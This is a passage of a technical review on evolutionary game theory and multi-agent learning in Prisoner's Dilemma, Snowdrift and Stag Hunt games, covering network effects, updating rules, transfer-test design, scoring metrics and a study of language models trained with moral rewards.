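
r > M / (M + R − P).

In all three example games, M is 0.4 and R − P is 1, so the threshold is 0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.29. In Snowdrift, cooperation is hardest to sustain when nearly everyone cooperates. In Stag Hunt, it is hardest when nearly everyone defects, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is equally hard whatever the mix of cooperators and defectors.

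The threshold for shared reward was 0.29 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.67 in Snowdrift and Stag Hunt, because the amount that cooperation adds to a partner's payoff differs between games. With assortment, a cooperator earns R when it meets another cooperator, and a defector earns P when it meets another defector. The difference, R − P, is the same in all three games.

Below the threshold, the same amount of assortment has a different effect in each game:

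| r | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperation dies out | Settles at 50% | Tipping point at 50% |
| 0.1 | Cooperation dies out | Settles at 64% | Tipping point at 36% |
| 0.2 | Cooperation dies out | Settles at 81% | Tipping point at 19% |
| Above 0.29 | Everyone cooperates | Everyone cooperates | Everyone cooperates |

A researcher who tested only r = 0.2 would conclude that assortment works in Snowdrift and fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although both games have the same threshold. The thresholds are equal only because greed and fear are the same size in the example payoffs. Lowering S to −0.6 in Stag Hunt would raise its threshold to 0.375.

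Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, give a general method for such calculations. They represent each of five mechanisms as a change to the payoff matrix of the Prisoner's Dilemma, then find the equilibria of the new matrix. Their model of competition between groups has m groups of up to n members, who play only within their group, and groups with higher payoffs grow and split faster. This model produces the assortment matrix above, with r = m / (m + n). With 100 groups of 200, r is 0.33 and cooperation wins in all three example games, but doubling the group size to 400 lowers r to 0.20. The result assumes that groups are large and numerous, that they rarely split, and that payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction.

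For cooperation between relatives, Taylor and Nowak instead add a share of the partner's payoff to the agent's own, which gives the shared-reward thresholds. The assortment and shared-reward matrices have the same threshold in the example Prisoner's Dilemma because its greed and fear are equal. Both then reproduce Hamilton's rule from biology, under which helping spreads if relatedness exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. An experiment in this game therefore couldn't distinguish assortment from shared reward, but one in Snowdrift or Stag Hunt could.

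Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes'*, conclude that reciprocity reduces only greed, whether agents rely on their own experience or on a partner's reputation. Competition between groups, kinship and networks also reduce fear. The difference matters most in Stag Hunt, where mutual defection remains an equilibrium under reciprocity but not under assortment above 0.29.

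### Why a network is not a value of r

Taylor and Nowak regard assortment as a consequence of a mechanism, so they ask how each mechanism produces it. On a network, assortment arises from the agents' behaviour, so cooperators may form clusters in one game and scatter in another, even if the links between agents are the same.

For networks where every agent has k neighbours, Taylor and Nowak add a term H to a cooperator's payoff against a defector and subtract it from a defector's payoff against a cooperator:

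H = [(k + 1)(R − P) − T + S] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]

This formula applies to death–birth updating, in which a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill its place, with higher earners more likely to succeed. In the example games, cooperation becomes dominant when H exceeds 0.4.

| Neighbours | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cooperation is dominant | Cooperation is dominant | Cooperation is dominant |
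| 4 | Defection is dominant | Exactly at the threshold | Exactly at the threshold |
| 8 | Defection is dominant | Settles at 69% | Tipping point at 31% |

Changing the updating rule can remove these effects. Under pairwise comparison, an agent compares its payoff with a random neighbour's and may copy that neighbour's strategy. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) gives the term for this rule as [S − (T − 1)] / (k − 2), with R = 1 and P = 0. The term is zero in the example Snowdrift and Stag Hunt games, whatever the number of neighbours, k. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is negative, so defection stays dominant.

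The difference probably comes from who competes with whom. Under pairwise comparison, a cooperator competes directly with the neighbour it has just helped, whereas under death–birth updating it competes with the other neighbours of an empty place, who may not have received its help. r doesn't capture this because it describes only whom agents play with. Both formulas also assume that payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces or gets copied, but many simulations use much stronger selection.

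### Clusters in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in *Nature* in 2004 that spatial structure often lowers cooperation in Snowdrift. This was surprising because Snowdrift is easier for cooperators than the Prisoner's Dilemma, where spatial structure unambiguously helps them, according to Doebeli and Hauert's *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (2005).

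EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial, describes a model in which agents occupy the sites of a lattice, a regular grid where each has three, four, six or eight neighbours. Each agent plays with all its neighbours, which then compete to replace it with their own offspring. A neighbour's chance of success is proportional to how much more it earned than the agent, and is zero if it earned less. In a large population with random meetings, this rule leads to the replicator equation, so random mixing is a fair baseline.

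In these Snowdrift games, T ranged from 1 to 2 and S was 2 − T. Random mixing then gives a cooperation rate of 2 − T, which is 80% at T = 1.2 and 20% at T = 1.8. According to Roca and colleagues, a lattice with eight neighbours raised cooperation above this baseline only when T was low, and reduced it when T was medium or high. According to EvoLudo, cooperators died out at high T where some would have survived under random mixing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with S = 1 − T, the lattice kept cooperators from dying out only when T was close enough to 1.

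The clusters had different shapes in the two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators survived in compact blocks, where most of their neighbours also cooperated. With the example payoffs and eight neighbours, a lone cooperator among defectors gets −3.2 in total, while each defector next to it gets 1.4. In Snowdrift the lone cooperator gets 3.2, so it can survive without a block. The best action in Snowdrift is to do the opposite of one's neighbours, and cooperators formed thin branches and small isolated groups. Defectors spread into any larger block until only a thin framework of cooperators remained.

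These shapes alone don't explain why cooperation fell below the level for random mixing. Roca and colleagues attribute the drop to the share of cooperators among each agent's neighbours. When cooperators start to form a cluster, the defectors beside it also gain cooperating neighbours, and in Snowdrift those defectors benefit more than the cooperators do. The cluster therefore stops growing once the local share of cooperators reaches the equilibrium, which is 50% in the example game. Because cooperators are clustered, their share of the whole population is then below 50%.

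The same bunching helps cooperation in Stag Hunt. In the example game, a population with 40% cooperators ends up defecting if it mixes randomly. On a lattice, some patches will by chance contain more than 50% cooperators, and these patches can grow until cooperators take over.

The calculation with r gave the opposite result for Snowdrift because it assumed that only cooperators meet extra cooperators. On a lattice, the defectors that compete with a cluster of cooperators are next to it, so they meet extra cooperators too.

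### The updating rule can reverse the result

Roca and colleagues tested whether such findings depend on the game or on the model. They simulated 10,000 agents on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours, under several updating rules. They varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 100 runs for each game. They also ran the games on random networks with the same number of neighbours, which separates the effect of the lattice from the effect of having few partners.

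The table summarises their results for lattices with eight neighbours, when half the agents cooperated at the start.

| Updating rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator rule: may copy a random neighbour that earned more | Almost no effect | Less cooperation | Much more cooperation |
| Moran rule: copies itself or a neighbour, with odds that rise with payoff | Almost no effect | Little effect | Somewhat more cooperation |
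| Unconditional imitation: always copies the best earner | More cooperation | More cooperation | Almost full cooperation |

Stag Hunt is the only game in which the lattice helped under all three rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the benefit nearly disappeared without unconditional imitation, the rule Martin Nowak and Robert May used in the 1992 study that popularized spatial cooperation. Doebeli and Timothy Killingback also used unconditional imitation in 1996, when they reported that space raised cooperation in hawk-dove, the same game as Snowdrift. Hauert and Doebeli later used a replicator rule instead.

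Roca and colleagues therefore dispute that cluster shapes explain the contrast between the two games. Nowak and May's Prisoner's Dilemma had S close to 0, the border with Snowdrift, where the payoffs don't change abruptly. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) likewise finds that, under the same updating rule, space tends to raise cooperation at low T and lower it at high T in both games. Hauert and Doebeli's result seems sound for their rule, and EvoLudo reports that it holds on different lattices and whether agents update together or one at a time. But it doesn't establish that space generally helps cooperation in one game and hurts it in the other.

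A short calculation shows how unconditional imitation works. On a lattice with eight neighbours, a cooperator at the straight edge of a large block has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones. The defector facing it has three cooperating neighbours and five defecting ones. With R = 1 and P = 0, the cooperator earns 5 + 3S and the defector earns 3T, so the block expands if

T − S < 5/3.

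With six neighbours, the limit rises to 2. In the example games, T − S is 1.8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1.0 in the other two. Blocks of cooperators should therefore expand in Snowdrift and Stag Hunt on both lattices, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma only with six neighbours. Two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the Prisoner's Dilemma just because they chose different lattices. This limit is only the most important boundary that Roca and colleagues found, so it is a guide rather than a complete prediction.

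Triangles in the network also affect the outcome. The clustering coefficient is the probability that two neighbours of an agent are neighbours of each other. On a lattice, it is 0 with four neighbours per agent, 0.40 with six and 0.43 with eight. Roca and colleagues found that outcomes on lattices differed much from those on random networks only when this coefficient was high. A new cooperator on such a lattice is likely to be next to several members of the cluster it has joined, which protects it. Rewiring 1% of the links left the outcome almost unchanged, since most of the triangles remained.

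Simulations must also run long enough for the population to settle. Roca and colleagues criticise an earlier study by Hauert for running only 48 steps on a 51 by 51 grid of agents, because populations of that size need well over 1,000. Stag Hunt games near the tipping point are especially slow, as a cluster may take a long time to fill the lattice. In Stag Hunt, the starting share of cooperators also affects the outcome under the replicator rule. But under unconditional imitation with eight neighbours, a two by three block of cooperators can take over, so the outcome is the same for a wide range of starting shares.

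### Networks with hubs

On a lattice every agent has the same number of neighbours, but in many real networks a few agents, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. In 2006, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts compared networks whose links were more or less evenly distributed, over a range of values of T and S. They found that a more uneven distribution favoured cooperation in all three games, including Snowdrift.

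A hub with 50 neighbours shows how this could happen in the example Prisoner's Dilemma. If all its neighbours cooperate, the hub earns 70 by defecting and 50 by cooperating. Either total is far more than an agent with four neighbours can earn, so the neighbours are likely to copy the hub. Once they all do, a defecting hub's payoff falls to 0, while a cooperating hub still earns 50.

This argument assumes that agents add the payoffs from all their neighbours. If they average them instead, no agent can earn more than 1.4 and the hub loses most of its influence. Studies of uneven networks should therefore report which method they use, and ideally test both.

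Networks can also make a Prisoner's Dilemma between neighbours resemble a different game across the whole population. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, studied agents that played the Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour. On even networks, cooperators and defectors tended to coexist, as they do in Snowdrift. On uneven networks, the population tended towards one action or the other, as in Stag Hunt. Researchers should therefore try several starting shares of cooperators on an uneven network, as they would in Stag Hunt.

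*Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* (Pinheiro and Hartmann, 2017) found that large populations playing the Prisoner's Dilemma needed some unevenness in the network but did best at an intermediate level. Uneven networks may also differ from lattices in their clustering and average number of neighbours. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) compares the effects of such properties in all three types of game, which is a better design than comparing one lattice with one uneven network.

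### Agents that learn from their own rewards

All these simulations spread successful strategies by reproduction or imitation. As Zheng and colleagues point out, imitators need to know their neighbours' strategies and payoffs, which is often unrealistic. Reinforcement learners need only their own rewards, but learning this way removes much of the advantage that a network gives cooperators. An imitator at the edge of a cluster may copy a cooperator that earned more because it had more cooperating neighbours, whereas a reinforcement learner compares its own two actions against the same neighbours. In the example Prisoner's Dilemma, it gains 0.4 per neighbour by defecting in any network.

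A memoryless learner should therefore eventually defect on a network, just as it does in a pair. If reinforcement learners keep cooperating there, they are probably reciprocating, meaning that they respond to their neighbours' past moves. A useful control gives agents new random partners every round but keeps the number of partners the same. If the agents still cooperate, fixed neighbours weren't necessary. If they stop, a second test without memory would help show whether reciprocity was responsible.

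Some patterns from the older studies reappear with learning agents. The death–birth formula favours cooperation more strongly the fewer neighbours there are, down to three, and in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* cooperation peaks at three or four neighbours. But the study attributes this peak to a balance between having enough information and being able to decide with it, so its result doesn't confirm the formula.

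Clusters also appear among reinforcement learners. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents learned with the help of reputation, and cooperation spread outwards from the edges of clusters. Agents in successful populations favoured cooperation more when more of their neighbours cooperated. In populations with little cooperation, nearly all agents learned to defect in some situations. In other situations, their estimates stayed close to the random starting values, probably because they had met those situations too rarely to learn from them. Such a population may be stuck because its agents lack experience rather than because they have a reason to defect.

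*Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) also combines reputation with Q-learning on a network, which makes it harder to tell what the network contributed. To isolate the network's effect, a study would need to run the same learners with reputation but random partners, and again on the network without reputation.

Learners can also create assortment by choosing their partners. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) placed deep Q-learners on a lattice where each had four neighbours. Each agent used one neural network to choose whether to cooperate and another to choose which neighbours to play with, and two agents played only if both agreed. The agents learned to prefer cooperative neighbours, which produced clusters and more cooperation than in a comparison model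 based on imitation.

However, these agents' training signal also compared their payoff with the population's average payoff for the other action. This brings back some social learning, so the agents weren't purely self-interested learners. The game was also a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with S = P = 0, so it contained greed but no fear.

Partner choice may work differently in the other games. If refusing to play is worth 0, a cooperator that refuses a defector avoids losing 0.4 in the example Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt, but in Snowdrift it gives up the 0.4 it would get for shovelling alone. Adding a constant to every payoff also changes the incentive to refuse. With the positive matrices recommended for showing to agents, even a lone cooperator gets at least 3, so a refusal worth 0 would always lower its payoff in that round. Mutual defection yields 5 in those matrices, so setting the payoff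 for refusal to 5 would restore the original incentives.

Published tests of reinforcement learners on networks have concentrated on the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is unclear whether lattices would also help them cooperate in Stag Hunt and hinder them in Snowdrift. The best hint for Snowdrift comes from a 2005 study by Marko Sysi-Aho and colleagues, which Roca and colleagues describe. Its agents chose the best response to their neighbours' current actions, which is closer to reinforcement learning than imitation is. With the same type of lattice and the same payoffs as Hauert and Doebeli used, spatial structure again raised cooperation for some values of T and lowered it for others, but the pattern was the opposite of theirs.

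Best responses can also raise welfare in Snowdrift without raising cooperation. On a lattice where each agent has four neighbours, cooperators and defectors can alternate in a chessboard pattern, which is the opposite of assortment. Each agent's neighbours then all play the other action, and with the example payoffs nobody gains by switching. The cooperation rate is 50%, the same as under random mixing, but the average payoff is 0.90 instead of 0.70.

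## Designing and scoring a transfer test

In a transfer test, researchers train an agent in one setting, stop its learning and score it in another. This checks whether the agent can play only the game it learned. A mechanism may produce such agents even if it raises cooperation in all three games when researchers train new agents for each one. The results are easy to misread, because playing the same way in the new setting can be either a success or a failure.

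### Four changes to keep apart

A test can change the payoffs but keep the game, for instance by moving from the example Prisoner's Dilemma to the 5-3-1-0 version. The best replies in a single round stay the same, but the minimum patience required for reciprocity rises from 0.29 to 0.50, so a policy that made sense under the old payoffs may no longer make sense.

A test can change the game itself to measure game transfer, which is how a policy trained on one game behaves in another without further training. The agent often needs to play differently in the new game. In a single round against a known defector, for example, it should defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt but cooperate in Snowdrift.

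A test can measure partner transfer, which is how a policy behaves in the game it trained on when paired with partners it never trained with. Many agents train in self-play, against copies of themselves, and may never have met a defector. Pairing them with different agents is called cross-play.

Finally, a test can change only the wording or the labels, for example by renaming "cooperate" and "defect" to "blue" and "green". The payoffs stay the same, so the agent's choices should not change.

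It is best to change one thing at a time. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest that assessed how well language-model agents carried social strategies over to new settings and unfamiliar partners. Deployed agents will face both, but a single score for both can't show which one caused a failure.

Researchers also need to check what the agent can observe. A Q-learner that follows a fixed rule and sees only the previous moves will respond to them in the same way in all three games. Testing it on a new game shows whether that rule suits the new payoffs. To test whether an agent responds to payoffs, researchers must let it see them, either in its input or through the rewards it receives during the test.

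### Training games, test games and controls

The basic design is a table with a row for each training game and a column for each test game. The diagonal shows how agents perform in the game they trained on, and the other cells show game transfer. A Harmony column can again serve as a control. The partners, number of rounds and wording should be the same in every cell.

Each row also needs several training runs. Two Stag Hunt runs with identical settings can end in opposite equilibria, so a thousand test games with one trained agent are weak evidence of what Stag Hunt training usually produces.

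Four controls go below the trained agents:

- The untrained agent shows what the training added.
- An always-cooperator and an always-defector show what an agent can score while ignoring both the game and its partner.
- An agent that reads the payoffs and best-responds shows what simple self-interest can achieve. Researchers must specify what it expects its partner to do. In the example below, it expects the partner to repeat its last move, and it opens by cooperating unless defection is dominant.

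The untrained control matters most for language models, which may cooperate often before any fine-tuning. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people whose partners were shuffled cooperated 28.5% of the time on average, while several open models exceeded 80%. If a researcher fine-tuned one of those models on Stag Hunt and it then cooperated 80% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the fine-tuning might have contributed nothing.

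### Ten rounds against three partners

Suppose training on the Prisoner's Dilemma has produced an agent that plays Tit for Tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's last move. It plays ten rounds each against an always-cooperator, an always-defector and another Tit for Tat player. The table gives its total payoffs in each game and those of the controls. The untrained agent chooses at random with equal odds, so its totals are averages.

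| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 19.6 | 20.4 | 19.6 |
| Always cooperate | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| Always defect | 15.4 | 15.4 | 6.6 |
| Best reply to the last move | 15.4 | 25.6 | 19.6 |
| Untrained | 15.7 | 21.5 | 9.5 |

Tit for Tat earns about 20 in every game, but the controls show that it doesn't transfer equally well to all of them. It has the highest total in the Prisoner's Dilemma and ties for the highest in Stag Hunt, but in Snowdrift it earns less than an agent choosing at random. The combined payoff of the pairs in Snowdrift is also lower with Tit for Tat (41.8 instead of 42.5). A paper that reported only cooperation rates would still count this as successful transfer, because Tit for Tat cooperates 70% of the time in Snowdrift and the random agent 50%.

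The ranking changes because of the matches against the always-defector. Tit for Tat cooperates with it once and then defects for nine rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, this limits Tit for Tat's loss to 0.4, while an always-cooperator loses 4. In Snowdrift, cooperating alone is better than mutual defection, so the always-cooperator gains 4 and Tit for Tat only 0.4. Retaliating lowers Tit for Tat's score by 3.6 and never changes the always-defector's behaviour.

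Tit for Tat and an always-cooperator are indistinguishable in self-play, because two copies of either one cooperate in every round and earn 10 each in all three games.

The payoff-reading agent looks only one round ahead, so it always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This earns it a total of 1.4 against Tit for Tat, whereas cooperating throughout would earn 10. In Stag Hunt, the best reply to a move is to copy it, so this agent plays exactly like Tit for Tat. A trained agent that plays Tit for Tat in Stag Hunt may therefore have learned either to reciprocate or only to best-respond.

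The choice of partners can also decide the ranking. If the Prisoner's Dilemma test included two more always-cooperators, always defect would earn 43.4 and Tit for Tat 39.6. Researchers should therefore report the result against each partner as well as the total.

### Choosing a score

Researchers can score the same games in several ways. Regret is the difference between an agent's total payoff and the most any agent could have earned against the same partners if it knew in advance how they would play. To measure the loss to an exploiter, researchers pair the agent with a partner that plays the best reply to the agent's policy, then calculate how much more the partner earns than the agent. The table shows which of the four fixed rules in the example does best on each score.

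| Score | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cooperation rate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate |
| Highest welfare | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate |
| Lowest regret | Tit for Tat | Best reply | Tit for Tat and best reply tie |
| Smallest loss to an exploiter | Always defect and best reply tie | Always defect | All four tie |

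The cooperation rate does not reflect which game is being played. Against these partners, it is 100% for always cooperate, 70% for Tit for Tat and 0% for always defect in every game. It also counts cooperation with a cooperator the same as cooperation with a defector.

Welfare adds up the agents' payoffs regardless of who receives them. When an always-cooperator meets an always-defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pair earns 10, with 14 going to the defector and −4 to the cooperator. The always-cooperator therefore scores higher on welfare than Tit for Tat, which earns a combined total of only 1 with the same partner. Welfare is a reasonable goal for someone who controls both agents, but a poor test of whether an agent can protect its own payoff against unfamiliar partners.

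Regret makes the games easier to compare. The best possible totals are 24.4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 28.4 in Snowdrift and 20 in Stag Hunt. Tit for Tat scores 19.6 in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, so its regret is 4.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. In Stag Hunt, no agent that starts without knowing its partner could do better overall. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 4 of the 4.8 comes from failing to exploit the always-cooperator, which a designer of cooperative agents would not count as a fault.

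The loss to an exploiter identifies the always-cooperator, which ends up 18 behind in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for Tat ends up only 1.8 behind, because its partner gains by defecting only in the last round. However, an always-defector gets a perfect score. In Stag Hunt, all four rules score zero because a self-interested partner has no reason to betray a stag hunter. A stag hunter can still lose 4 to a partner that defects out of fear or habit, so a Stag Hunt test needs an always-defector as well as an exploiter.

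These scores fail in different ways, so reporting several makes sense. The most useful are both players' payoffs for each partner tested, because readers can use them to calculate welfare and see who gained.

### Finding the rule behind the choices

An agent's score doesn't show what rule it followed. One way to find the rule is to record the agent's choices in games with different values of T and S. Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) did this with 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*. R was always 10 and P always 5, while T ranged from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10 in an 11 by 11 grid of games. On the common scale (R = 1, P = 0), T ran from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1.

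Each person played 13 to 18 rounds, with a new anonymous partner and a randomly chosen matrix every time. Two randomly chosen colours stood for the actions, so the words "cooperate" and "defect" couldn't influence anyone. Points earned tickets in a lottery for shopping vouchers.

Over the whole grid, people cooperated 49% of the time, close to the 50% that the equilibria predict, but only because the errors in the individual games nearly cancelled out. They cooperated 29% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma (0% predicted), 40% in Snowdrift (50%), 46% in Stag Hunt (50%) and 80% in Harmony (100%).

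The researchers then described each person by their cooperation rate in each of the four games and used a clustering algorithm to group similar people. They found four types that each followed a recognisable rule. The last three columns below show the result of applying each rule to the example payoffs.

| Type | Share | Cooperates when | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
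| Envious | 30% | S is at least T | No | No | No |
| Pessimist | 21% | S > P | No | Yes | No |
| Optimist | 20% | T < R | No | No | Yes |
| Trustful | 17% | Almost always | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The other 12% cooperated about half the time in every game. Optimists go for the highest payoff in the matrix and Pessimists avoid the lowest. Envious players cooperate only if they can't end up with less than their partner, so they defect even in some Harmony games, where defecting lowers their own payoff.

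A test that used only the Prisoner's Dilemma would group the Envious, the Pessimists and the Optimists, 71% of the sample, together as defectors, although they behave differently in other games. Averages can also hide the types. Optimists and Pessimists make opposite choices from each other in both Snowdrift and Stag Hunt, but with the example payoffs, the rules and shares imply similar average cooperation in the two games, about 44% in Snowdrift and 43% in Stag Hunt.

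The grouping remained when the researchers dropped up to 55% of the players at random, and it vanished when they shuffled the choices among players, as it should if the types are real. But each person made only about 15 choices, or three or four per game, so an individual's type is less certain than the overall pattern. The names of the types are also interpretations, and Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues acknowledge that Trustful players may have had motives other than trust.

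The same method should work better on learning agents, because a researcher can collect hundreds of choices at every point on the grid and map the agent's rule directly. The grid should include Harmony games with S above T, such as T = 0.2 and S = 0.8, because they distinguish an Envious player, who cooperates there, from one who always defects. Both defect in all three example games and in the Harmony game at T = 0.6 and S = 0.4.

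But a grid of single rounds can't detect reciprocity. Tit for Tat always cooperates in its first round with a new partner, so it would cooperate in every game on the grid and look Trustful. Identifying it requires repeated play with partners that sometimes defect.

### Partners that the agents have never met

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a set of tests that pair reinforcement learners with unfamiliar partners in grid worlds. Agents can train in a world for as long as their designers like, but they never meet the test partners during training and can't update their policies during the test. The main score is the tested agents' average payoff. A secondary score, the partners' average payoff, can reveal agents that do well at others' expense.

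Several of the worlds are based on matrix games. Players walk around collecting items that stand for cooperating or defecting, and when two of them interact, the mix of items each one holds determines its probability of cooperating. The matrix then sets the rewards. A player can watch what its partner is collecting and respond before they interact, which is impossible in an ordinary matrix game.

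In worlds with many players, the test can also vary how many of them are strangers. In "resident" mode the tested agents are the majority, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In "visitor" mode they are the minority and must fit in with others' habits. A third mode fills every place with copies of one policy, which can expose an agent that does well only because others do the work.

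*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) added two-player versions with repeated interactions. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, which the paper calls Chicken, each have ten types of test partner. The table lists six of them with the replies the paper recommends.

| Test partner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | Defect |
| Always defects | Defect | Cooperate |
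| Defects forever after one betrayal | Cooperate | Mostly cooperate |
| Tit for Tat | Cooperate | Alternate |
| Cooperates for a while, then defects | Cooperate, then retaliate | Defect, then cooperate |
| Defects until punished, then plays Tit for Tat | Punish, then cooperate | Punish, then alternate |

No fixed action does well against all six. An agent must defect to tell an always-cooperator from a partner that never forgives a defection, and doing so may ruin the rest of the game. Agapiou and colleagues therefore suggest cooperating first and retaliating if necessary, even though this gives up the chance to exploit an always-cooperator.

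Whether an agent should alternate with Tit for Tat depends on the payoffs. In Melting Pot's Snowdrift game, T is 5, R is 3, S is 2 and P is 0, so alternating earns an average of 3.5 a round and steady cooperation earns 3. With the example payoffs, alternating would earn 0.9 and steady cooperation 1. An agent that learned to alternate in Melting Pot would therefore do better to cooperate steadily in the example game, although both games are Snowdrift.

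Melting Pot's scaling also needs care. Melting Pot scales most scores so that a random agent gets 0 and an agent trained directly against the test partners gets 1. In Coins, a game similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In some other tests, the agent trained against the test partners did no better than the random one. Raw payoffs and simple fixed controls would have made both problems obvious.

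Melting Pot was designed to test transfer to new partners, not to new games. Its worlds can differ in what agents observe and which actions they have, so a policy from one world may not run in another. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) adapts it to test game transfer by training on five worlds and testing on a sixth. The six include all three dilemmas. This shows whether training on several games helps with a new one, but not which of the five helped. Identifying that requires the table with one training game per row.

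### Checklist of confounds

Before concluding that an agent has carried cooperation from one game to another, a researcher should rule out these simpler explanations:

- The agent learned a label. If the first action means "cooperate" in every game, an agent that always picks the first action will seem to transfer perfectly. Swap the labels and the order of the actions at random, in training as well as in the test, and check that the choices follow the payoffs.
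- The agent recognised the game. A language model has probably read about the Prisoner's Dilemma and may recognise its name, its story or the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0. Leave out the name, change the story and use unusual payoffs. Giving one game's payoffs under another game's name shows which of the two the model follows.
- The agents met only copies of themselves. Include at least an always-cooperator, an always-defector and a reciprocator. The name of a benchmark doesn't guarantee this: *CoDreamer* (2024) reports results on Melting Pot but states that it left out the special test scenarios, because it was studying cooperative performance and not social generalisation. In the 2021 Melting Pot tests, some agents trained on shared reward matched selfish ones in Stag Hunt self-play, then scored close to random with unfamiliar partners because defectors exploited them.
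- Each game had only one matrix. The agent may have responded to the size of one payoff and not to the type of game. A grid of correctly labelled games would help to show which.

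## What happens when agents trained on one game play another

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then had it play four other games, including Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, without further training. One version had learned not to defect against a partner that had just cooperated, and kept to this rule in every game. Another had learned to cooperate, and kept cooperating even in a game where both players did best by defecting. Further tests suggest that the models responded partly to the labels of the actions and the layout of the payoff table, so the study is only weak evidence that a language model can carry a principle from one game to another.

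### Four rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The model was Gemma2-2b-it, which Garcia Segura and colleagues also used in their work on opponent shaping. In each round it received a payoff table (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), both players' previous moves, and a request for the action that would earn it the most points. In the prompt, cooperation was labelled "action1" and defection "action2", and the game's name did not appear. The partner was either a Tit for Tat player or a second language model that was also learning.

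Tennant and colleagues trained separate versions of the model on different rewards:

- Selfish: the model's own payoff.
- Norm: a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- Welfare: the sum of both players' payoffs.
- Selfish plus norm: the model's own payoff, minus 3 whenever it broke the norm.

The researchers call the norm reward "deontological" and the welfare reward "utilitarian". The model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two action labels. The researchers trained it against Tit for Tat for 1,000 episodes of five rounds each, and repeated the training five times for each reward.

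The selfish version learned to defect, although cooperating would have earned it more. Against Tit for Tat, steady cooperation earns 3 a round, while steady defection earns 4 once and 1 from then on, so cooperation is better for any player with a discount factor above one third. The agent probably learned to defect because the training scored each round separately, and defecting always earns 1 more within a single round.

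The norm version almost never defected against a cooperator. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, although its reward was 0 for either action after its partner defected. The welfare version reached mutual cooperation. The version with both rewards cooperated about half the time and largely followed the norm.

Some versions trained on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on the norm or welfare reward for another 500. They only partly stopped defecting during training, but in the later tests they played much like the versions that had never trained on the selfish reward.

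In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a model can maximize the welfare reward without using the payoffs. Two cooperators earn a total of 6, a cooperator and a defector earn 4, and two defectors earn 2. Cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the partner does, so a model that always answers "action1" (cooperate) gets the same reward as one that adds up the payoffs and picks the larger sum. The norm reward doesn't depend on the payoffs.

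### Five test games and a random partner

Each trained model then played ten five-round matches of each game against a partner that chose actions at random. Cooperation was now labelled "action3" and defection "action4". The Stag Hunt matrix was the one *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* uses as an illustration. For Snowdrift, which the study calls Chicken, the matrix was Poland and Hutter's, in which taking turns scores higher than mutual cooperation.

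The other two games are not social dilemmas. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers. They get 3 and 2 if they both choose the first action, 2 and 3 if they both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. In Defective Coordination, each player gets 1 if both "cooperate", 4 if both "defect", and nothing otherwise.

The norm version almost never defected after its partner had cooperated, in any of the five games, and it mostly defected after its partner had defected. The welfare version nearly always cooperated, whatever the payoffs or its partner's last move.

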